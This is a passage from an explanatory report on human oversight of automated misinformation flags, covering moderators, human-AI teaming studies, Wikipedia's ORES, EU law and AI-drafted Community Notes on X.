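- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues were thinking of high-risk uses of AI, but their conditions make sense for small decisions too. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and they leave open how to work that out.

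### The reader facing a flag

Readers have full power over their own conclusions and almost none over the flag, which the next thousand readers will still see.

Epistemic access is also usually poor. A verdict flag doesn't show the detector's score, the evidence it found or how often such flags are wrong. Linking to the evidence helps only if the reader has time to open it, and people look at a post on a phone for less than two seconds on average. Readers arguably have self-control, since nobody forces them to hurry, but they choose to keep scrolling.

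Readers' intentions may not fit the role of overseer either. Most people open a social media app to see what their friends are doing or to be entertained, and some will be pleased to see a flag on a post by a politician they dislike. There is nothing wrong with this, since checking the platform's software is not their job.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, requires oversight to be deliberate rather than incidental. By that standard, a reader who happens to catch a wrong flag isn't overseeing the system. The reader's judgement still protects them, but the platform can't count it as oversight of its flags.

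Sterz and colleagues also argue that people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible for the outcome. Readers who can't see what a flag is based on don't meet the second, so it would be unfair to blame them for believing it.

### The moderator facing a queue

Moderators who review flags before they appear can reject them, which readers cannot do. Community Notes raters have the same power over notes. The main difficulty is time. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and its detector flags 135,000 of them, the same proportion as in the earlier example. At 30 seconds per flag, the review would take about 140 eight-hour shifts every day. Five minutes per flag is still little time to check a statistic, but it would raise the total to about 1,400 shifts.

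The review is worth this expense only if moderators judge the posts for themselves. The table shows what two invented moderators would do with the 135 flags on 1,000 posts. The careful one approves 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, while the deferential one approves 95% and 50%.

| | Correct flags shown | Wrong flags shown | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 95 | 30% |
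| Careful moderator | 36 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Deferential moderator | 38 | 47.5 | 44% |

The careful moderator turns a poor detector into a fairly good one. The deferential moderator makes the flags only slightly more accurate, and most of those that readers see are still wrong. Neither moderator sees the ten false posts that the detector missed.

Several features of the job make moderators more likely to defer to the software. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure, exhaustion and what other researchers have called "learned carelessness", which develops when a system works well for so long that people stop checking it. Accountability can also backfire, because moderators who have to write a report only when they overrule the software have a reason to agree with it.

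Some remedies are easy to adopt. Moderators can practise on examples of the software's mistakes, and they can judge a post before they see whether the software flagged it. Judging the post first suits paid moderators much better than readers of a feed.

### When a person and software do better together

People who call for a human in the loop often assume that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

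Both analyses used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

| The combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help improved people's performance on average, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 analysis used AI agents to search the literature and extract the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there is reason for some caution about its results. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI working alone.

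The average hides a large difference that matters for flags. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for both:

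| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Judging unfamiliar posts seems more like judging the hotel reviews. Readers in several of the flag experiments were right only slightly more often than chance, so they are unlikely to be good at correcting a detector. A resident judging a post about their own city may be more like the bird experts.

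A higher score for the software is not enough reason for platforms to remove people from the decision, because only readers can decide what they believe. It is also hard to tell in a real feed whether the person or the software performs better. In the earlier example, a person who believed every post would be right more often than the detector but would catch no false posts.

For moderators, the more useful lesson may be to divide the work between people and AI. In most experiments in the 2024 analysis, both the AI and the person made the whole decision, and the person had the last word. Only three assigned the AI and the person separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison can't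 show cause and effect.

For the post about dog bites, the software could find the city's records and a moderator could decide whether they contradict the claim. The moderator would then be doing something the software does badly, instead of guessing whether its verdict is right.

Moderators could also improve if they learned when they had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 analysis and found that feedback on outcomes, along with explanations from the AI, looked promising. Readers of a feed rarely get such feedback, but a platform could add posts with known answers to a moderator's queue and reveal the answers afterwards.

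### What flags did on Wikipedia

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with invented feeds. Wikipedia is a rare example of flags used in a real low-stakes setting, where they directed the attention of volunteers who could change the outcome.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Software called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to damage the article. If the score passed a threshold, volunteers who had turned the feature on saw a coloured mark beside the edit in the list of recent changes. The mark had three levels, "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". A volunteer who agreed that the edit was damaging could revert it, which restores the earlier version of the page.

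Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so comparing the two groups would not show what the flags did. The researchers instead compared edits that scored just above a threshold with edits that scored just below it. These should be almost equally damaging, since the thresholds were fairly arbitrary, but only the edits above the threshold were flagged. A sudden jump in reversions at the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

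The jumps were large. These are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia:

| Threshold | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The top row is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Volunteers tripled their reversions at "maybe damaging", but they still left more than four in five of those edits in place, so they were not simply obeying the flag. Still, two nearly identical edits had very different chances of being reverted because one scored slightly higher. Bots on some editions automatically revert edits at the highest threshold, so the bottom row may partly reflect their reversions.

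#### Fairness to unregistered editors

Anyone can edit Wikipedia without an account, and at the time of the study the list of changes showed these editors' internet addresses instead of usernames. Volunteers tend to be suspicious of their edits. If volunteers scrutinise only unregistered editors, they treat good edits by newcomers unfairly and miss bad ones by regulars.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
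|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between registered and unregistered editors shrank from 18 percentage points to less than 6. ORES was biased against unregistered editors, yet its flags made the volunteers' decisions more equal because they drew attention to bad edits by people whom volunteers had tended to trust. Volunteers reverted more edits from both groups, with a bigger increase for registered editors, so unregistered editors were not treated more leniently than before.

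In a second comparison, between registered editors with and without a profile page, the flags widened the gap instead of narrowing it. Editors without a page are often new. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the flag raised the reversion rate for their edits from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a page. It would have been hard to predict which gap the flags would narrow and which they would widen.

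Equal treatment matters less if the reversions are wrong. To measure this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid a reversion. For unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% of reversions just below it to 2.81% just above. That is a mildly good sign, but volunteers also reverted far more edits above the threshold. Multiplying the share by the reversion rate gives about 1.0 disputed reversions per 100 edits just below the threshold and 1.4 just above. The third person may also have seen the flag and hesitated to object.

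These volunteers came much closer to meeting the four conditions than readers of a feed do. They could compare the edit with the earlier version side by side, could restore the earlier version, and had chosen to spend their free time protecting an encyclopaedia. Anyone could then see and undo their decision. The study is good evidence that a flag can direct the attention of such people, but it provides little evidence about people scrolling through a feed.

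### Oversight as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms and found that they rely on people to catch errors, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Giving people explanations or letting them overrule the software doesn't solve the problem, because they often overrule it in the wrong cases.

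The policies then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use and by shifting the blame for its mistakes to the person who acts on its output. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' poor investigation, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

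Green is mainly concerned with courts, police and welfare offices, where the stakes are much higher than for a flag on a post about dog bites. But the pattern also fits a platform that promotes its detector as accurate and then, when a flag is wrong, points out that readers were free to decide for themselves. This shifts the blame to readers for an error that only the platform could have prevented.

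Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and give evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the algorithm before the agency could use it. A private platform has no obvious equivalent of that democratic approval, but before launching a detector it could run a trial with deliberately wrong flags, publish the results, and leave the detector off if readers did worse with it.

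### Lighter oversight for small decisions

One reply to Green is that low stakes permit lighter oversight. A wrong flag seldom does irreversible harm, so a platform can let some mistakes through if it finds and corrects them soon enough, for instance by checking samples, hearing appeals and publishing error rates. This is less of a rebuttal than it seems, because Green criticises oversight that relies on human judgement at the moment of each decision, and sampling and published error rates are closer to the institutional oversight that Green recommends.

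Reviewing a random sample of flags takes much less time than reviewing them all. If 30% of flags are right, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points of that figure, no matter how many millions of flags the platform has shown. At five minutes per flag, the sample takes about four shifts to review, compared with 1,400 for a full day's flags.

False posts that the system fails to flag are harder to measure because they are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of the 865 unflagged posts are false. A random sample of 400 unflagged posts would contain only four or five false ones, too few for a useful estimate, so auditors would need to sample several thousand posts or concentrate on those that scored just below the threshold. They would also need extra samples from small languages and communities. A group that receives 2% of the flags would contribute about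 eight to a sample of 400 flags, and auditors could easily overlook a rule that wrongly flagged many of its posts.

Outsiders can do some of this work. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings, which found that 37.3% of the videos examined by hand had a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no warning. Any such audit needs several people to check each post, because even professionals often disagree, and it should publish how often they disagreed alongside the error rate.

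Appeals reveal errors that a sample may miss, since a post's author often knows the most about it. But Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know how to appeal or won't bother. Nobody appeals on behalf of readers who believed a wrong flag, and the author of a false post has no reason to complain that it wasn't flagged. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the flags are accurate.

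Platforms can get more out of each appeal by treating it as a possible sign of a faulty rule. When the first person complained that a joke containing "oxygen" and "frequency" had received a COVID-19 label, Twitter could have looked for every other tweet that the same rule had labelled. One successful appeal would have corrected thousands of flags, including those on tweets by people who hadn't bothered to appeal.

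The form that people fill in also matters. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to report an inappropriate post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. (Their "flags" are these reports, not marks on posts.) People felt the process was more transparent if the form showed the platform's guidelines, and felt they had more of a say if it included a text box. A form for disputing a wrong flag would presumably benefit from the same features. But the experiment measured how fair the process felt, and a platform could include a text box and never read what people typed.

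Lighter oversight is inadequate when a flag has larger consequences. If a flag also cuts an article's future views by 80%, as Facebook's demotions typically did, a person should review it before it takes effect. The same applies if one person or group keeps getting wrong flags, even when each does little harm. Sampling is useful only if somebody acts on the results, so the platform should decide beforehand how low precision can fall before it switches a type of flag off.

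### What European law requires

European Union law provides for several of these safeguards, but it is unclear how far they cover a flag that does nothing except appear on the screen.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) governs how platforms treat what their users post. Article 17 requires a platform to give the poster a statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of a post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement must mention any use of automated tools. Under Article 20, the poster can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 allows the poster to take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint-handling duty.

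The act gives removal and demotion as examples of restricting visibility and doesn't mention labels there. A bare label leaves the post where it was, which suggests that it isn't a restriction, but platforms sometimes report labels as restrictions. Sekwenz found about 1.42 million reports of "labelled content", filed under measures that affect visibility, among 153 million statements about synthetic media in the EU's public database of statements of reasons. This shows how platforms fill in the database, but a court might read the law differently.

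Even if a label counts, Article 17 applies only when the platform acts because the post is illegal or breaks its terms. A mistaken claim about dog bites may not meet either condition. The poster's rights are much clearer if the platform also demotes the post for breaking its rules on misinformation.

Article 15 addresses the system as a whole by requiring platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. A reader of such a report could find the overall accuracy satisfactory without realising that most flags are wrong, as in the earlier example with 89.5% accuracy.

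Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and remain aware of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some in hiring and policing but not ordinary misinformation flags, so a platform that wants its moderators to resist automation bias will have to act voluntarily. An amendment in force since July 2026 has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

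### Who should see and change what

A workable system would give each person the part of the job they are able to do:

| Person | Should be able to see | Should be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The claim in question, the evidence with a link, whether a person reviewed the flag, and how often flags of this type are wrong | Their own conclusion; they can also report a wrong or missing flag |
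| Poster | The same, plus the reason for the flag and any effect on the post's reach | The post itself; they can also appeal to a person with the power to remove the flag |
| Moderator | The post first, then the software's evidence and verdict, and other posts flagged by the same rule | The flag, its wording and, in an emergency, the rule behind it |
| Auditor | Random samples of flagged and unflagged posts, with scores, appeals and corrections | Whether a type of flag stays in use, according to limits published in advance |

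Suppose the software checks the post about dog bites against the records of another city with the same name and wrongly flags it. A reader who opens the link may notice the wrong state at the top of the page and report it. The poster can appeal with the right records. The moderator then removes the flag, searches for other flags caused by the same mix-up, and sends a correction to people who saw them. If the auditor's next sample contains more flags based on records from the wrong place, the platform has to switch off that type of flag until it has fixed the problem.

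That last power goes beyond current EU law. The *Digital Services Act* requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can recommend changes, but a platform may decline to make them if it explains why.

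## AI-drafted Community Notes that human raters approve or reject

Community Notes on X is the largest working system in which software drafts a correction and people decide whether readers see it. Twitter started the programme as a pilot in January 2021, and X admitted the first AI writer, software that proposes notes, in September 2025. Contributors, the volunteers who write and rate notes, have to approve an AI writer's note before it is displayed.

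*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail, using data from June 2026. All six researchers are describing their own product, since they work for SpaceXAI, which runs both the notes system and its busiest AI writer, the Community Writer. However, outsiders can check much of what they report, because they have published the writer's code and X publishes the notes and ratings.

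### From a request to a displayed note

Suppose the post about dog bites appears on X. It would go through these steps:

1. Users ask for a note. They can use a request feature, or simply reply "@grok is this true?", which X counts as a weaker sign that the post needs one.
2. X adds the post to a feed for AI writers. The largest feed takes in about 24,400 posts a day, and a single question to Grok can be enough. The smallest takes in about 430, each with several requests.
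3. The Community Writer predicts whether a note on this post would win approval, and drops the post if the chances look poor. Otherwise, two versions of Grok research the claim and either draft a note or decline.
4. Further programs filter the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, so a note saying that a photograph is out of context must link to a page with the same photograph.
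5. Contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A purple label tells them that AI wrote it.
6. An algorithm displays the note, rejects it or leaves it undecided. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings for display and five for rejection.
7. Meanwhile, the Community Writer checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

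Most posts drop out long before step 5. Over four weeks in June, the largest feed produced these results for the Community Writer:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first prediction | 116,649 |
| Had a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Had a displayed note | 946 |

Raters therefore saw one of these notes on about 1.3% of the posts. Many of the others presumably needed no note, and some got a second chance in a smaller feed after more users had requested one. But the first prediction also mistakenly discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that later got a displayed human note. Of all the posts on X that ended up with such a note, 73.4% were in the feed and only 55.8% remained after the prediction.

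### How the algorithm looks for agreement

If X simply counted votes, a large group of like-minded raters could display any note it wanted. The algorithm instead uses past ratings to work out who tends to disagree with whom, and favours notes that both sides like. It turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with a formula:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

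The scoring algorithm searches for the numbers, including each note's helpfulness score and slant, that best reproduce all the ratings. Only the helpfulness score counts towards whether a note is displayed, and support from one side mostly affects the slant.

Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes on the dog-bite post. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1. The baseline is 0.5.

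| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | Helpfulness | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Note B has the higher average, but Note A gets a much higher helpfulness score because the minority likes it too.

The algorithm is given no information about politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoint the algorithm finds on X closely matches the left-right divide. It might find a different one in another country. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, describes such a case in its March 2026 opinion, *Community Notes*. If a country's contributors disagreed mainly about a football star, the algorithm would look for agreement between the star's fans and critics, and miss the country's political divide.

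Agreement between raters who usually disagree also doesn't prove that a note is sound. The Board warns that groups who disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and could then approve a harmful note about it.

### What the quota rewards

An AI writer has to pass tests of its links, tone and relevance before its notes reach raters. After that, the number it may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

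hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / all notes counted

A writer's daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate over 14 days, which leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If 15 of 100 counted notes were displayed, 5 were rejected and 80 stayed undecided, the hit rate is 15 minus 5 out of 100, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500, the maximum. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two a day.

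These standards are demanding. By a similar count, raters on average find 10.4% of human notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

The quota protects volunteers from having to rate too many bad notes, but it also gives operators who want a larger quota a reason to avoid divisive claims, including many political ones. An accurate note that divides raters lowers the hit rate exactly as much as a pointless note that leaves them undecided.

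### The company's figures

Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers. In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because weak notes are deleted early. This saves volunteers' time, but a few early raters and a prediction can stop a note from being displayed.

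AI-written notes seem to be only partly an addition to human work, although the researchers call them additive. Their figures show that X now displays 186 notes for every 100 it displayed before. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of those 186 in September, everyone else supplied about 89. Those 89 include notes by other AI writers, so the number of displayed notes written by people has probably fallen by more than a tenth.

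The calculation assumes that June's share still applied in September, and it can't show that AI caused the fall. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported that the community of contributors shrank in 2025, with 8.4% fewer people writing at least one note a month. But *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute covering September 2025 to March 2026, found that people kept proposing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose sharply.

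### Why many posts have only AI notes

Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, 30% only from people and the rest from both. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to propose an alternative.

X displayed the AI note, so enough raters must have found it helpful. But the researchers have no evidence that anyone considered writing another. Contributors may have lacked the time, since researching a note takes much longer than rating one. They may also not have seen the post until a draft was waiting for ratings. In the earlier study of questions to Grok, most of the posts had no note. Posts commonly lack a human note, so the lack of one is weak evidence of what people thought of the AI note.

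X could test the inference by holding back AI notes on a random sample of posts for a day. If people then wrote many more notes on those posts, the AI notes had been making human notes unnecessary. If they wrote hardly any more, a lack of time or interest would be the better explanation.

### AI and human notes compared

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and are independent of the Community Writer, but they tested their own software and have published research with members of X's notes team.

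De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, also report display rates, as does R Street. The results seem to contradict one another:

| Study | Posts compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | The same posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| R Street | All posts with notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All posts with notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |

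In the first comparison, the AI writer usually wrote its notes later than people did because it could see a post only after enough users had reported it, whereas human contributors could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66% of their notes before the AI wrote its own. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score, because the algorithm pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero until there is enough evidence to outweigh the pull. Suppose one note has 51 ratings and another has 22, raters like them equally, and both would score 0.4 without the pull. If the pull is equivalent to adding five ratings of zero, the first note scores 0.36 and the second scores 0.33. X would display only the first if the threshold lay between those scores.

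Li and Bakker adjusted for this by keeping only raters who had rated every note on a post and running the algorithm again. AI notes then scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. They also reached the display threshold more often, 2.40% of the time compared with 1.89%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both rates are low because the adjustment left only about eight ratings per note.

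The simplest comparison uses people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human one 13.2% of the time. Raters therefore liked this AI writer's notes slightly better than people's, a result very different from the raw figures. The raw figures still matter, because a good note that arrives too late to collect ratings doesn't help readers.

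Li and Bakker say that raters across the political spectrum rated AI notes more positively. This is true of the averages, but the size of the advantage varied with raters' politics. In one version of the analysis, it was about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

The other two studies compare AI and human notes on different kinds of posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already reported, while people write notes on anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams. Human notes on the posts Li and Bakker studied were displayed about twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI lead in the last two rows may therefore come from the choice of posts, although R Street attributes it to the quality of the notes.

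R Street also estimates that X could nearly double the number of displayed AI notes if volunteers gave more ratings to 7,040 notes that had too few. This is probably optimistic because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that got enough ratings for a decision. Raters may have skipped many because they saw no use for them.

#### Correct but unnecessary

The complaint that most distinguishes raters' criticism of AI notes from their criticism of human notes is that the post didn't need a note. On posts with both kinds, Li and Bakker found that 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes gave this reason, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Their AI writer often took jokes and opinions literally, as Twitter's rule about oxygen had done in 2020. R Street describes a note that correctly said a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people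 had discussed there.

Volunteer raters called AI-written notes incorrect about as often as human-written ones, but none of the three studies had experts check whether the displayed notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes, so the figure doesn't show how accurate AI-written notes are.

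### When people correct the draft

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and can also suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions from the first three months.

Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those expressing a value judgement. The final versions scored higher than the first ones, and suggestions that disputed a draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest gains. This is encouraging evidence that people can improve the software's drafts, although there was no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions.

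However, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed. A typical one had five raters, half the number it would normally need. Each new version also needed new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. The process takes more effort than a simple rating, and most volunteers can't give that much.

Part of the difference may come from the posts themselves. About three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other notes, and De and colleagues leave open whether those posts were harder to check.

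### False claims without notes

More drafts don't help if raters disagree about them. In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update of the count. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that fifty notes were proposed to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree, even though anyone could verify the fact.

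NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found the same gap on a larger scale before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that only 13 of the posts with false election claims in NewsGuard's October count had a note. The other 93.1% had none, which implies a sample of about 189 posts. At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, who controls X, and none of his had a note.

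NewsGuard's count shows that most false claims on an important subject can have no note displayed even when many more notes are being displayed overall. It doesn't show where the system failed; perhaps nobody proposed a note, or raters were split or too slow. It also can't show that AI writers made things worse. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%) displayed no accurate note. According to the Oversight Board, that sample consisted of posts for which someone had already proposed an accurate note, so this percentage and NewsGuard's measure different things.

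Notes also arrive late. In R Street's data, the median time from writing a note to a decision on it was about six hours for both AI and human notes. The median post was already more than three hours old in the largest feed and more than ten in the smallest. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, but that doesn't help people who have already seen the post.

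### Meta's version

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes based on X's algorithm. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checking programme had led to "too much censorship", a claim that professional fact-checkers reject. Meta also told the Oversight Board that contributors can add context to opinions and to politicians' posts, which its fact-checkers don't cover. It added that a note carries no penalty, whereas Meta may show a post to fewer people after fact-checkers rate it false.

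The second argument has some merit, but Meta could have dropped the demotions and kept the fact-checkers. Notes also depend on fact-checkers, who are among the most cited sources in the notes displayed on X. If Meta's withdrawal leaves fact-checkers with less money, contributors and AI writers will have less to cite.

The Board had "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because so few appear and they take so long to do so. It advised Meta to keep them out of countries in crisis and, at first, out of those with a history of large disinformation campaigns. Meta had given the Board little data, so the Board relied mainly on research about X. It did not compare Community Notes with fact-checking. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria and said it would still remove falsehoods likely to cause imminent physical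 harm or interfere with elections.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme. It has given no date for the change. (The article in The Straits Times comes from the news agency AFP, which is one of Meta's fact-checking partners and so has a stake in the outcome.)

Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to admit AI writers. Contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a person has to submit it. That makes somebody responsible for each note, though it doesn't ensure that that person has checked it.

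### What raters control

On X, raters have real power over which notes are displayed. The Community Writer's software removes the least promising notes before submission, and raters approve only about one in ten of those it submits. They reject the others or leave them undecided. Raters meet the conditions for effective oversight better than readers do, because they volunteered for the task and can change the result.

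Raters have much less influence over which notes reach them. They can't approve a note on a post that the software dropped, and for many posts they have no second note to choose from. Their past ratings do shape later drafts, since SpaceXAI trained one version of Grok and several of the filters on them. But this training teaches the software to predict approval, so if raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it won't teach the software to avoid it.

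The choice of posts and wording also rests with very few operators. In autumn 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes, according to Indicator. A blind spot in one program can now affect thousands of posts. Even when many raters approve its notes, their judgements are no more independent of the program than those of the crowds that followed a shared AI label.

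Notes written by people don't always provide an independent check either. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of them cited Grok's posts on X as a source. Grok can therefore answer the question that brings a post into the feed, draft a note on that post, and be cited as a source in a person's competing note.

### A cue or a verdict

A note on the dog-bite post might read "City records show 410 bites in 2023 and 430 in 2025", with a link. This is the evidence flag described earlier. AI notes suit this form because they always include a source, and Li and Bakker's raters were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than those in human notes.

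However, most of the system encourages notes that reach a conclusion. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. SpaceXAI instructs Grok to write notes that are convincing as well as objective. The tests and filters favour notes that settle the post's claim, so a note such as "Does the source count bites, or reports of bites?" would probably do badly. Readers who know how the system works also know that people who usually disagree have approved the note, which is a good reason to believe it but does little to prompt them to open the link.

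Most readers, then, probably treat a displayed note as a verdict with its evidence attached. The raters who assessed the note before it appeared are the people most likely to have examined that evidence.
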